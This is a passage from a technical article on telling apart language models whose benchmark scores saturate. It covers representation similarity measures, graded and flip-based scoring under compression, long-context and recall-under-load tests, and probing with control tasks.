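The same paper reports an experiment in which the scores really are equal. "Student" networks learned to imitate a "teacher" on an artificial seven-class task, and the teacher and all the students averaged 99.9% accuracy. Students trained to match the teacher's logits had a mean canonical correlation of 0.999 with it, whereas those trained to minimise the KL divergence reached only 0.58.

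In a second task, with bird images, a linear probe could read attributes such as crest colour from the teacher's hidden vectors. The probe's accuracy was 17 points lower for one group of logit-trained students and barely above chance (3%) for the KL-trained students, even though the KL-trained students were better at naming the species.

These results are limited to networks with only 2 and 10 dimensions in the last layer. In both tasks, the logit-trained students also ended up with the lower KL divergence, so part of the difference may come from poor training of the other group rather than from what the KL divergence does not measure.

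### Evidence from language models

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 14 language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on 800 questions about mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations. They measured how similar the models' internal representations were with centred kernel alignment (CKA), an index that equals 1 when two sets of vectors have the same shape apart from rotation and overall scale. For pairs of models, CKA averaged 0.897 on questions both got right and 0.959 on questions both got wrong, so their representations were less alike when both answered correctly.

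Sorting the questions by difficulty gave a similar pattern. CKA was 0.897 on questions that at most four models solved and 0.830 on those that at least ten solved. The gap was nearly the same in a check with two models of about 70 billion parameters. The pattern reversed in mathematics, where CKA was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones.

Usama and Chang also split each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict whether the model's answer would be correct. Average CKA was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. Usama and Chang conclude that language models encode questions similarly but reason about them differently.

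The evidence for this conclusion is shaky. Usama and Chang also report a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274. In a follow-up on models without instruction tuning, they give a gap of 0.117 between hard and easy questions, but the figures they report, 0.962 and 0.827, differ by 0.135. Untrained models were more alike than trained ones (0.864 against 0.612), so a high CKA may reflect a shared architecture more than anything the models learned.

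Usama and Chang's test of cause and effect is also weak. A probe that predicted one model's correctness was 66% accurate on another model, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions that the probe relied on changed 1.5% of answers in a test limited because only five questions were solved by all 14 models, and 5.5% in a larger test. They infer that the models share this information but hardly use it. But a model may not use information about whether an answer is likely to be right to produce that answer, so removing it could leave the answers unchanged even if two models reason identically.

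The study mainly tests the reverse possibility, that similar representations can accompany different behaviour. It also does not compare models with equal scores, since the models' accuracy ranged from 24.5% to 70.9%.

Shi and colleagues study a case closer to equal scores, because they start with answers that are correct. Their benchmark contains 4,411 facts and mathematics problems, with 76,766 queries that vary the wording, format, context and language. They record the hidden vector at the end of each question, before the model starts to answer, and compute a "latent state stability" for each item.

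1. A linear map, fitted separately for each layer, carries the vectors into a common space. The vectors for each type of variation, such as paraphrases, are then averaged within each item.
2. A rotation, rescaling and shift remove any movement common to all items, such as the general effect of switching language.
3. D is the distance that remains between an item's average and its vector for the original question, divided by the typical distance between two different items of the same kind. The calculation takes the median over types of variation and the mean over the last quarter of the layers.
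4. The stability is 1/(1 + D). A value of 0.5 means that rewording the question moved the item as far as the typical distance between two different items.

Among questions that Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly in their original form, accuracy on types of variation left out of the stability calculation was 83.8% for high-stability questions and 66.3% for low-stability ones. Accuracy on the original questions couldn't separate the two groups because it was 100% for both. Gemma-2-9B and Yi-1.5-34B also differed in stability (0.71 and 0.58) despite nearly equal accuracy (96.1% and 96.0%).

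It is less clear how much this adds to what the outputs already reveal. Shi and colleagues tried to predict which items a model would fail, and scored each predictor by the chance that it ranks a random failed item above a random item the model got right. For Qwen2.5-7B, a predictor based only on outputs scored 0.715. Adding latent state stability raised the score to 0.717, and then adding a measure of how well distances between items are preserved raised it to 0.733.

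The model rankings also depend on the method. Using the raw hidden vectors without the linear map gave a ranking that correlated at only 0.47 with the main one, so the difference between Gemma and Yi might not hold under another reasonable method. A model can also be stable without being accurate. Gemma-3-1B solved 2.2% of the mathematics problems and had a stability of 0.68 on them, while Qwen2.5-32B solved 75.6% and had a stability of 0.57.

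### When a hidden difference matters

As long as nobody modifies models 1 and 2 in the table and the computer calculates exactly, they give the same output for every input. Their internal differences therefore don't matter to someone who only wants to use them as they are.

The objection fails once someone alters the models. For example, adding random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each coordinate of the hidden vector for France gives Rome a higher logit than Paris 1.7% of the time in model 1 and 9.0% of the time in model 2, because the output vectors for the two cities are further apart in model 2.

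Fine-tuning (training a finished model further) can also separate them. Suppose a developer trains both models to answer "Lyon" for France, using one step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 that changes only the output vectors. The step changes another prompt's logits in proportion to the dot product of the two prompts' hidden vectors. For France and Italy, this product is 0 in model 1 and 9 in model 2. Lyon's logit for Italy therefore stays at 0 in model 1 and rises to 0.86 in model 2, so the previously indistinguishable models now give different probabilities.

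Braun and colleagues found the same kind of effect when they added noise to the weights. They proved that among two-layer linear networks that fit the training data equally well, those with the smallest hidden activations and output weights are least affected by the noise. They then applied the output-preserving changes described earlier to digit classifiers. Without noise, the altered networks had the same test error as the originals. As the noise grew, networks with rescaled, duplicated or superfluous neurons got worse faster than the originals, although duplication did less harm because the noise in the copies partly averaged out.

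Compression often stores weights at lower precision, which also changes them, so models with equal scores may lose different amounts of accuracy when compressed. This is still a prediction for language models, because rounding errors aren't independent random noise and the networks in these experiments were small.

Other differences appear without any change to the model, when it receives inputs that the benchmark lacks. Braun and colleagues altered some digit classifiers so that they responded differently only to input patterns absent from the training images. The outputs on the training images stayed the same, but noise in the input raised the altered networks' test error. The study of latent stability may show a similar effect in language models, since questions with identical scores in their original form had different results when reworded.

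But a difference in how two models represent the benchmark's own items doesn't necessarily predict such failures. Braun and colleagues proved that in two-layer linear networks, the hidden vectors for the training inputs carry no information about the error on a new dataset. Whether this also holds for language models has to be tested experimentally.

### Which differences a metric should ignore

Anyone who builds a metric for representations has to decide which transformations it should ignore. The table lists the main cases for the last layer.

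| Difference between two models | Visible in benchmark accuracy | Visible on other inputs | Visible after noise, fine-tuning or compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated hidden vectors, with output vectors rotated to match | No | No | Only if the method treats coordinates separately, as rounding does |
| Any other invertible linear map, cancelled by the output vectors | No | No | Yes, in general |
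| Clusters in a different order, with the same top tokens | No | Possibly | Possibly |
| Different responses to inputs that the benchmark lacks | No | Yes | Possibly |

Which differences a metric should ignore depends on what the metric is for. If it measures what information a linear probe could read from a representation, it should ignore every invertible linear map, as canonical correlation does, because a probe can adjust its weights to compensate. But such a metric would treat models 1 and 2 as identical and miss the difference that affects how well they withstand noise or fine-tuning. A metric meant to predict that should account for lengths and angles and ignore little more than rotations.

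In their 2025 paper, Nielsen and colleagues describe a long-running disagreement about which transformations a similarity measure should ignore. They base their own measure on the maps that leave a model's probabilities unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues, who introduced CKA, argued for ignoring only rotations and reflections, partly because these don't affect how gradient descent proceeds. Nielsen and colleagues don't claim that their choice is right for every purpose.

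This choice can largely determine the result. When Shi and colleagues removed the movement common to all items, the squared movement fell by between 93% and 96%. A metric that included the common movement would mostly have measured the general effect of rewording, not whether the model retained a particular fact.

A metric can also ignore too much. If a model combines the hidden vectors of model 2 with the output vectors of model 1, its logits for Italy are 6 for Paris, 3 for Lyon and 6 for Rome, so Paris and Rome tie. Yet a linear map still relates its hidden vectors perfectly to those of model 1, and the output vectors are the same. Nielsen and colleagues (2026) point out that, in general, perfect canonical correlations for both sets of vectors don't guarantee equal outputs. A metric meant to predict behaviour from the last layer therefore has to compare the hidden and output vectors together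 and require that the map between the models' hidden vectors cancels the map between their output vectors.

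## Getting more information from the outputs: graded scores and recall under load

If a benchmark is saturated, the easiest remedy is to get more information from the models' outputs, because this doesn't require access to their activations. An evaluator can score each answer more finely than right or wrong, count how often two models' answers differ, or make the task harder until the models start to fail. All three methods can distinguish models that saturated accuracy can't, but the differences they show can be misleading.

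### Graded scores for one-token answers

Suppose the correct answer to a question is a single token. One model gives it a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.9999.

| Score | p = 0.99 | p = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 | 1 |
| Log-probability, ln p | −0.01005 | −0.00010 |
| Log loss, −ln p | 0.01005 | 0.00010 |
| Log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)) | 4.6 | 9.2 |

Log loss for a whole test is the average of −ln p over the items, so lower is better. If there are only two possible answers, the log-odds equal the logit difference, which is the correct answer's logit minus the wrong answer's.

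The second model is 100 times less likely to pick a wrong token, but its log-probability is only about 0.01 higher, a gap that would easily disappear in an average over items. Log-odds stretch the region near 100%, so the same gap becomes 4.6 logits. For a similar reason, *Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) used a logit difference to study how language models judge moral questions. The score was the log of the total probability of four tokens that express approval, such as "Acceptable" and "yes", minus the same quantity for four that express disapproval. On 59% of the benchmark examples, the probability of "Acceptable" was below 0.1, where a sizeable shift in the logits hardly changes the probability.

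Graded scores can separate models that make no errors. Suppose two models answer all 500 items correctly, but one model's log-odds are higher by 0.5 on average, and this difference has a standard deviation of 2 across items. The standard error of the average difference is 2/√500 ≈ 0.09, so the average difference is 5.6 standard errors above zero.

But such a lead may reflect only the scale of the logits. The model in the first section gave Paris, Lyon and Rome logits of 9, 6 and 5. Doubling them to 18, 12 and 10 doubles the margin from 3 to 6 and raises the probability of Paris from 93.6% to 99.7%. The order of the tokens stays the same, so no answer changes on any item. Halving the sampling temperature, which divides the logits before softmax, has the same effect.

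Log loss guards against this trap only when a model makes errors. Suppose a model answers two-option questions, getting 98% right with log-odds of 4 for the correct answer and 2% wrong with log-odds of −4. Its log loss is 0.098, and doubling the logits raises this to 0.160 because log loss penalizes confident errors heavily. At 100% accuracy, doubling the logits would always lower the log loss. Just below 100%, a few items dominate the score. In this example, the 2% of questions that the model gets wrong account for 82% of the original log loss.

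A simple correction is to divide a model's average margin by the standard deviation of its margins across items. Doubling every logit doubles both numbers, so the ratio stays the same. A distortion that stretched large margins more than small ones would still affect the ratio.

For multiple-choice questions, a graded score should also compare the right option with the wrong ones. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects to scoring models by the perplexity of the correct option alone (the exponential of its average log loss per token), because this doesn't show whether the model can tell that option from the others. The paper also criticises the Brier score, the sum of squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome. If each of four options is correct equally often, a model that always puts 100% on option A averages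 1.5, and one that always gives each option 25% averages 0.75. The second score is much better, although neither model uses the question.

For models that write out their reasoning before answering, the probability of the final token is a poor graded score, because once the reasoning has reached a conclusion, that probability is often near 1 whether the conclusion is right or wrong. Running each item many times and recording the share of correct runs gives a graded score that includes the variation in the reasoning.

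### Exact match over several tokens

When an answer has several tokens, exact match requires all of them to be right. The probability of the whole answer is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. If each token has the same chance q of being right, an answer of L tokens is right with probability q^L.

| Success per token | 10-token answer | 100-token answer |
|---|---|---|
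| 50% | 0.1% | below 0.01% |
| 70% | 2.8% | below 0.01% |
| 90% | 34.9% | below 0.01% |
| 99% | 90.4% | 36.6% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.0% |

Steady improvement per token can therefore look like a sudden jump in exact match. This effect was central to a dispute about emergent abilities, which small models lack and larger ones seem to gain abruptly. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many of these jumps were artifacts of the metric. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by token edit distance, the number of token changes needed to turn the output into the reference answer, and the jumps became smooth curves.

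Later work suggests that the metric explains only some of the jumps. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* argues that emergence can persist under continuous metrics. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) had already found abrupt improvement on three text-generation tasks under every metric provided, including several that give partial credit. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergence as contested.

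A smooth score may not measure the ability in question. The 2025 survey gives the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724, where an answer of 2724 is only one token away from the correct one but is wrong by 7,000. On a word-unscrambling task, *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found that token edit distance improved steadily with model size at first, then levelled off, and that it correlated poorly with exact match.

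Partial credit can also make a method look better than it is. For techniques that change facts stored in a model, *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) compared the share of tokens that matched the target with a language model's judgement of whether the answer was correct. With extra context in the prompt, an editing method called WISE scored 0.592 on token matches but 0.482 on judged correctness, and another called GRACE scored 0.036 and 0.003.

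Near the ceiling, the multiplication makes models easier to tell apart. Suppose two models get 99.9% and 99.99% of tokens right. On 500 one-token answers, the expected gap between their scores is 0.6 standard errors. On 500 answers of 100 tokens each, the expected scores are 90.5% and 99.0%, a gap of about 6 standard errors, because each item tests 100 tokens. If a model's errors tend to occur together in the same answers, its score will be higher than the formula predicts, so evaluators should measure exact match on long answers directly.

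### Answers that change while accuracy does not

Another way to get more from right-or-wrong scores is to compare answers item by item. This is especially useful for checking quantization, which compresses a model by storing its weights at lower precision. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta and colleagues (2024) proposed counting "flips", the answers that go from right to wrong or from wrong to right after compression. *Calibrate the Decisions That Change the Future* (2026) points out that the flip rate is the sum of these two kinds of change, while the change in accuracy is their difference, so the flip rate includes changes that cancel out in the accuracy.

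In *The Vulnerability Window*, Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026) studied reward models, which score candidate answers so that a developer can select the better ones or train on them. The test, RewardBench, has 2,985 pairs of answers, and the reward model should give the better answer in each pair the higher score. Compressing a one-billion-parameter model to four bits per weight changed 119 of its decisions (a flip rate of 4.0%). Its accuracy only fell from 88.41% to 88.38%, because 60 decisions changed for the worse and 59 for the better. Across six reward models and four compression methods, the flip rate ranged from 1.1% to 12.3%.

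McNemar's test can't detect this kind of change. Its statistic depends on the difference between 60 and 59, so the test gives no evidence that either version is more accurate (p = 1.00). Someone who wants to replace one model with the other also needs to know how often they disagree.

Decisions with small margins are the most likely to flip. If compression adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to a margin m, the decision flips with probability Φ(−|m|/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A decision with a margin of σ flips 15.9% of the time, and one with a margin of 2σ flips 2.3%. In the 30 combinations of reward model and compression method that Shewale and colleagues checked, 89% to 100% of flips had margins below 2σ. Under one method, the share of decisions with margins that small fell from 24.9% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters to 7.0% for one with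 8 billion.

The formula is less reliable for predicting how many decisions will flip. It overestimated the total in all 30 combinations, typically by 20% to 45%. For language models that compare two answers in words, its estimate could also be far too low. It predicted that 23.6% of one such model's decisions would flip, but 37.6% did.

Flips can matter even when accuracy holds steady. In six comparisons, compression changed which of 64 candidate solutions a reward model chose as best on 14.6% to 65.7% of mathematics problems. The final answer changed on only 2.6% to 9.6% of problems, because many of the different solutions reached the same answer. The flip rate on RewardBench correlated with downstream change across the six comparisons (rank correlation 0.89), though six is a small sample for judging a predictor.

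A flip count needs a baseline, because answers can change even without compression. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) ran the uncompressed 16-bit version of a 27-billion-parameter model in two other software setups. In each, 0.5% of the model's decisions differed from the reference run. An 8-bit version changed 0.8%, so much of its apparent effect could be ordinary variation between setups. A 4-bit version changed 3.2%, well above the 0.5% baseline, although its accuracy did not measurably change.

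Lower accuracy also makes some flips unavoidable. Suppose compression lowers a model's score on four-option questions from 70% to 61%. Replacing a random 20% of the original answers with guesses would produce the same loss. It would turn 10.5% of all answers from right to wrong and 1.5% from wrong to right, for a flip rate of 12%. Only flips beyond that 12% would suggest an effect that the accuracy loss doesn't explain. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) used this kind of baseline for a different flip, in which a model's answer changes when the options appear in another order. Lower precision made the two models more sensitive to the order, but no more than expected from their loss of accuracy. The evidence against an additional effect was weak, because real errors tend to repeat across orders and the random replacements didn't.

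Counting flips becomes less informative as accuracy approaches 100%. If two models both score 98%, at most 4% of items can be right for one and wrong for the other, and if both score 100%, none can. Graded scores can still reveal differences between such models. Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *BEFORE THE FLIP*, tested compressed models that answer yes-or-no questions about images. Only 265 of 9,000 answers flipped, but compression could still shift the yes and no scores towards those the model produced when the researchers replaced the image with average image tokens. This suggests that the compressed model used the image less, even on questions where its answer hadn't changed.

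Graded measures of the same change can differ in size or even direction. *Measuring and Reducing Cross-Vendor Mismatch in Language Models* (Fuadi, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares the outputs of the same models on NVIDIA and AMD chips, whose arithmetic differs slightly. For Jais, an 8-billion-parameter model, doing the AMD calculations at higher precision cut the squared difference in logits by 43% and the KL divergence by 37%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, rose only from 60.86% to 61.00%. For another model, OLMoE, the same step lowered the KL divergence by 3.8% but raised the squared logit difference by 10.7%.

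These small differences can affect later training. Fuadi and colleagues fixed every random seed and trained two student models to imitate the same teacher, one from its outputs on AMD hardware and the other from its outputs on NVIDIA hardware. The students gave different answers to 431 MMLU questions.

KL divergence can't replace counting flips. Dutta and colleagues found that the two correlate well, but *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) shows that the relationship between them depends on the text. Across 802 compressed or otherwise altered models, the rate at which the most likely token changed followed a power law in the square root of the divergence. The same divergence came with fewer changes on GSM8K than on ordinary text, because a few tokens accounted for most of the divergence on GSM8K.

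### Harder and altered items

Harder items restore the information lost at ceiling, since a test is most informative when models get about half the items right. Adaptive testing chooses each new item based on the answers so far, to keep accuracy near that level.

An adaptive test still needs items that the best models often get wrong. If they solve nearly everything in the pool, the test has only easy items left to choose from. How long a harder pool stays useful depends on how fast models improve. A model that gets an item right half the time will get it right 98% of the time once its ability has risen by 3.9 logits. Even on FrontierMath's Tier 4, the best score had reached 88% by June 2026.

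Programs that generate test items at adjustable difficulty save people from having to keep writing new ones by hand. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH* (Jain and Velingker, 2026) describes a generator for long-context tests. A typical prompt has a list of random words about 128,000 tokens long, and the model has to find five consecutive words that satisfy a condition, such as being in alphabetical order. The table shows some of the scores for three models with high reasoning effort, on 100 prompts per task.

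| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find all runs of five words that match given letter strings | 99% | 93% | 59% |
| Same task, with near-matches added | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| Find five words in alphabetical order | 97% | 62% | 43% |
| Same task, with eight almost-sorted runs scattered through the list | 1% | 0% | 2% |
| Same task, with those runs grouped near the target | 98% | 70% | 64% |

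The plain alphabetical task separates the three models clearly. Scattering eight decoys pushes all three to the bottom of the scale, where differences of one or two points mean nothing. A floor hides differences as a ceiling does, so a much harder test can also fail to tell models apart. It is better to increase the difficulty in small steps and report the score at each step. With fewer than eight decoys, for example, the models might have scored in the middle of the scale.

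The models may have been able to do the task despite their low scores. Jain and Velingker limited most runs to 16,000 output tokens, and reaching that limit was the main cause of failure. Raising the limit to 128,000 increased GPT-5.4's score on the plain alphabetical task from 62% to 92%. All three models in the table now have successors, which may already do better on the decoy tasks.

Changing the test items can reveal as much as making them harder. In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) trained an image network to distinguish closed outlines from open ones, and it reached 99.95% accuracy. It also did well on several kinds of altered image, such as those with curved outlines, but its accuracy fell almost to chance when the lines had a different colour or width. Such changes would hardly affect a person who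 understood what a closed outline is, which suggests that the network solves the task differently.

### Why needle tests fill up

A needle-in-a-haystack test hides one short fact, the needle, in a long text and asks the model to return it. This was hard for a while because many models lost track of information in long inputs. But with a single needle, the model has only one fact to find, and the rest of the text is irrelevant once it has found it. Making the text longer gives the model more to search through without adding facts it has to keep apart.

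By 2023, simple retrieval tasks no longer separated larger models. In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2023) tested 18 models on 15 sets of retrieval tasks, such as naming the city in a short story. All models with more than 7 billion parameters reliably solved every task, and even the smallest GPT-2 could handle the simplest questions. Variengien and Winsor also recorded the probability of the correct token, which can still vary after accuracy has stopped rising.

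Newer long-context tests add other demands. The descriptions below follow Jain and Velingker, except for BabiLong, which *Q-RAG* (Sorokin, Buzun and colleagues, 2025) uses to evaluate a retrieval system.

| Test | What the model has to do | What makes it harder than a single needle |
|---|---|---|
| NoLiMa | Find a fact with little wording in common with the surrounding text | Literal matching of words helps less |
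| MRCR | Reproduce one particular reply from a long conversation | Many similar essays and poems compete with the right one |
| Graphwalks | Explore a large network of connections listed in the prompt | The answer requires a search with many steps |
| BabiLong QA3 | Combine at least three facts scattered through the text | The order of events matters |

These tests leave more room for models to differ, but a failure is harder to interpret. A model that gets a BABILong question wrong may have missed a fact, confused the order of events or combined the facts incorrectly. To measure recall itself, it helps to keep the question simple and increase the load, which is the number of items the model must hold at once.

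### Recall under increasing load

*In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) measures recall with prompts that list K pairs of an entity and a one-token task assigned to it. Each prompt ends with a query for the task of one randomly chosen entity, sometimes after a block of distracting text. The model is correct if it gives the right task a higher logit than any other task in the pool. Guessing from the whole pool would succeed 4% of the time.

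They summarise each model's results by K₅₀, the load at which recall has fallen halfway to chance.

1. Measure the model's recall p(K) at many loads, from one pair to 64.
2. Rescale it to r(K) = (p(K) − b)/(C − b), where C is the model's recall with a single pair and b is chance. This makes r equal 1 at a load of one and 0 at chance.
3. Fit a smooth S-shaped curve to r against the logarithm of K, and read off the load at which the curve crosses one half.

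For a model with 95% recall on a single pair, K₅₀ is the load at which recall falls to 49.5%, halfway between 95% and 4%.

With one pair, 11 of the 12 models had recall between 0.918 and 0.99, and the other, Pythia-160M, had 0.589. A single-pair test would therefore separate most of these models poorly, even though they range from 125 million to nearly 3 billion parameters. Differences were larger under a heavier load. In a related experiment with eight pairs, recall ranged from 0.27 to 0.96 across eight models.

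K₅₀ tended to rise with model size. The fitted relationship is K₅₀ = cN^0.82, where N is the number of parameters and c is a constant, so doubling N multiplies K₅₀ by about 1.8. The 95% confidence interval for the exponent is 0.67 to 1.25, or a factor of 1.6 to 2.4 per doubling. The fit uses only 11 models from four families, and Ravulapalli and Chadha found the relationship after looking at the data, so it needs confirmation on new models.

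Size also poorly predicts any particular model's recall under load. OPT-1.3B had a K₅₀ of 38.1, while the fitted line gives about 13 or 14 for its size. In a broader but coarser comparison of models with up to 12 billion parameters, recall in the Pythia family crossed the halfway point at 3 to 6 pairs, whether the model had 410 million parameters or 12 billion. The median crossing was 3 pairs for models with older training recipes and 16 for those with newer ones. This comparison put OPT-1.3B's crossing at 10 pairs, so the two comparisons don't always agree.

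### When a model outlasts the test

A load test can also reach a ceiling. OLMo-2-1B's recall was still above the halfway point at 64 pairs, the highest load tested, so we know only that its K₅₀ is above 64. A value known only to lie beyond the measured range is called censored. The coarser comparison stopped at 24 pairs, and three models reached that limit.

Recording OLMo-2-1B's K₅₀ as exactly 64 would underestimate it. Ravulapalli and Chadha left the model out of the fit, which avoids this error but removes a model that is unusually good for its size. A regression for censored data would be better because it can include the model using only the fact that its K₅₀ is at least 64.

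They also measured the area under each model's rescaled recall curve, which doesn't require a crossing point. This area rose with model size across all 12 models, so the association doesn't depend on excluding one. But the area can also saturate if recall stays perfect at every load tested. The most direct solution is to extend the range of loads until every model's recall falls below the halfway point.

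### Why one capacity number is not enough

K₅₀ describes the middle of the recall curve, whereas most applications need recall close to 100%. Models may rank differently there because some decline more gradually than others. On the fitted curve, the load at which a model keeps a share q of its single-pair performance is K_q = K₅₀ × ((1 − q)/q)^(1/β), where β is the steepness of the decline. Suppose model A has K₅₀ = 20 and β = 1.0, and model B has K₅₀ = 12 and β = 1.8. Model A looks better by K₅₀, but it keeps 90% of its single-pair performance only up to 2.2 pairs, compared with 3.5 for model B.

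Ravulapalli and Chadha don't report such a reversal. But the measured steepness ranged from 0.5 to 1.8, and models with a higher K₅₀ tended to decline more gradually, as model A does. An evaluator who needs 95% recall should therefore measure the highest load at which each model achieves it, rather than infer that load from K₅₀.

The measured loss of capacity also depends on the baseline. Adding 256 tokens of distracting text lowered recall even with a single pair, by 0.137 for the median model and by 0.538 for Pythia-410M. The median model kept 54% of its K₅₀ if C in the formula is recall without the distraction, but 96% if C is recall with it, because the lower baseline already includes most of the loss. The same data could therefore be reported as showing that distraction nearly halves capacity or that it barely affects it.

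Longer lists also contain more text, so part of the decline may come from the number of tokens or the distance to the relevant pair. Keeping the total length and the position of that pair fixed would isolate the effect of the number of pairs.

Asking for every pair in a list, instead of one at random, gives still more information. If a model recalls each of 50 pairs correctly 99% of the time on average, its chance of recalling all 50 can range from 50%, if no list contains more than one error, to 99%, if the errors always occur together. If the errors are independent, the chance is 60.5%. Two models with the same near-perfect recall on single questions could therefore differ greatly on a task that requires the whole list.

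### What the outputs leave undetermined

Even a complete recall curve doesn't show why a model fails. Ravulapalli and Chadha illustrate this with a simple two-stage account, in which a model retains the right value with probability s and, if it has retained it, finds it with probability a. If either stage fails, the model guesses, and is correct with probability b. Its recall is then p = b + (1 − b)sa, which depends on s and a only through their product.

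With chance at 4%, a recall of 52% means that sa = 0.5. A model could get this score by losing half of the values and always finding the ones it keeps, or by keeping every value and finding only half of them. The same ambiguity can arise at every load, so two models could have identical recall curves even though one loses values and the other fails to find them.

Unlike the ceiling problem, this ambiguity appears only when recall drops below 100%, which is where a harder test is meant to put the models. At 100% recall, both stages must be working perfectly under this account, so there is no failure to explain. Increasing the load can show that one model recalls more than another, but not whether they differ in what they store or in how well they retrieve it.

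Graded scores don't resolve this either. A low probability for the right answer could mean that the model has lost the value or that it can't connect the value to the question. Even identical probabilities for every token can come from different hidden vectors, as the previous section showed.

Intervening in a model can provide evidence that its outputs can't. Variengien and Winsor ran a model on a prompt that asked for the city in a story, and saved the activations from a middle layer at the last token. They then inserted these activations while the model processed a different story with a different question. The model tended to answer with the city in the new story. This suggests that the middle layers represent what the question asks for and that later layers retrieve it from the text. In 98 of 106 combinations of model and task, the correct answer kept at least 70% of its original probability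 after an intervention that forced the model to separate these two steps.

The experiment separates understanding the request from finding the answer, but it uses tasks that the models could mostly solve, so it doesn't show which stage fails when a model has to keep track of dozens of pairs. To find out, researchers would have to check whether the right value is still present in the model's activations when it answers wrongly.

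## Measuring how easily a property can be read from a representation

When a model answers wrongly, a probe can test whether its activations still contain the right value. Probes are also useful for comparing models that answer everything correctly, because a property may be easier to read from one model's representations than from another's.

Unfortunately, probe accuracy has a ceiling too. It can exceed 90% for trained networks, for untrained ones and even for labels chosen at random.

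### The standard procedure and its ceiling

A typical probing experiment has five steps.

1. Choose a property and collect text with labels for it, such as sentences in which people have marked each word as a noun, a verb and so on (its part of speech).
2. Run the frozen model on the text and save the vector for each labelled word at one layer.
3. Split the sentences into training, development and test sets.
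4. Train the probe on the training vectors, and use the development set to decide when to stop.
5. Report the probe's accuracy on the test vectors, and repeat for other layers or models.

Much of the evidence about the ceiling comes from ELMo, a 2018 language model with a bottom layer of word vectors that ignore context (layer 0) and two recurrent layers that add it. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, compared ELMo with a copy in which random matrices replaced all the weights above layer 0. A probe on layer 1 identified parts of speech with 97.8% accuracy in the trained network and 95.7% in the random one. For classifying named entities, such as people and places, the figures were 95.0% and 93.5%.

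The random network does well partly because it keeps the trained word vectors. Most words have one usual part of speech, and a probe on layer 0 alone reached 91.3%. The random matrices then mix in information about neighbouring words, which a probe with enough training data can learn to use. An accuracy of 95% is therefore weak evidence about what the upper layers learned in training.

### Control tasks and selectivity

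A probe may also succeed by memorising. If it can identify each word from its vector, it can learn that "dog" is a noun without the representation grouping nouns together. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure this capacity with labels that a probe can only memorise. For parts of speech, their method works like this:

1. List every distinct word in the text.
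2. Draw a random tag for each word from the 45 tags in the real task, keeping the frequencies of the tags roughly the same.
3. Give every occurrence of a word its random tag. If "run" draws "adjective", it counts as an adjective in every sentence.
4. Train a probe of the same design on the same vectors to predict the random tags.
5. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real tags. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

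Accuracy on a control task has its own ceiling, because a probe can only guess the random tag of a word that was not in its training data.

The table shows results for ELMo's layer 1. "Rank 10" means that the linear probe can use only 10 independent directions in the vectors.

| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
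| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All five probes score within 0.3 points of each other on the real tags, but their scores on the random tags range from 64.0% to 93.2%. Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units to the linear probe raises accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones, so the small gain on the real tags may come from the probe's extra capacity. Dropout, a popular way to restrain probes by randomly switching off units during training, barely changed the selectivity of probes with hidden layers. Shrinking the hidden layer, training on fewer sentences, and penalising large weights (weight decay) at the right strength all worked better.

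Choosing the most selective probe can also miss information. In a harder task, probes had to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. The probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on real labels and 93.0% on random ones, a selectivity of −0.7. A simpler bilinear probe had a selectivity of 6.6 but scored 89.0% on real labels. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the simpler probe misses some information about sentence structure, so the less selective probe may be the better choice for this task.

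*Reasoning as State Transition* (2026) uses information theory to bound the training accuracy a probe can reach by memorising labels. If the model holds no information about N independent, balanced two-way labels, and the probe's weights can store P bits, Pinsker's inequality limits training accuracy to 1/2 + √(P ln 2/(2N)). With 1,000 bits and 100,000 labels, the limit is about 56%.

A control task gives every occurrence of a word the same tag, so it has only as many independent labels as there are distinct words, which is far fewer than the number of occurrences. A probe that takes ELMo's 1,024-dimensional vectors as input and has one hidden layer of 1,000 units has over a million weights, more than enough to memorise a tag for each word.

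### Objections to selectivity

Selectivity depends on the representation as well as the probe. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe predicted real part-of-speech tags with 97.2% accuracy from ELMo's layer 1 and 96.6% from layer 2, but its selectivity was 26.0 on layer 1 and 31.4 on layer 2. They suggest that the probe relies more on word identity in layer 1, so the higher accuracy there doesn't prove that layer 1 represents parts of speech better.

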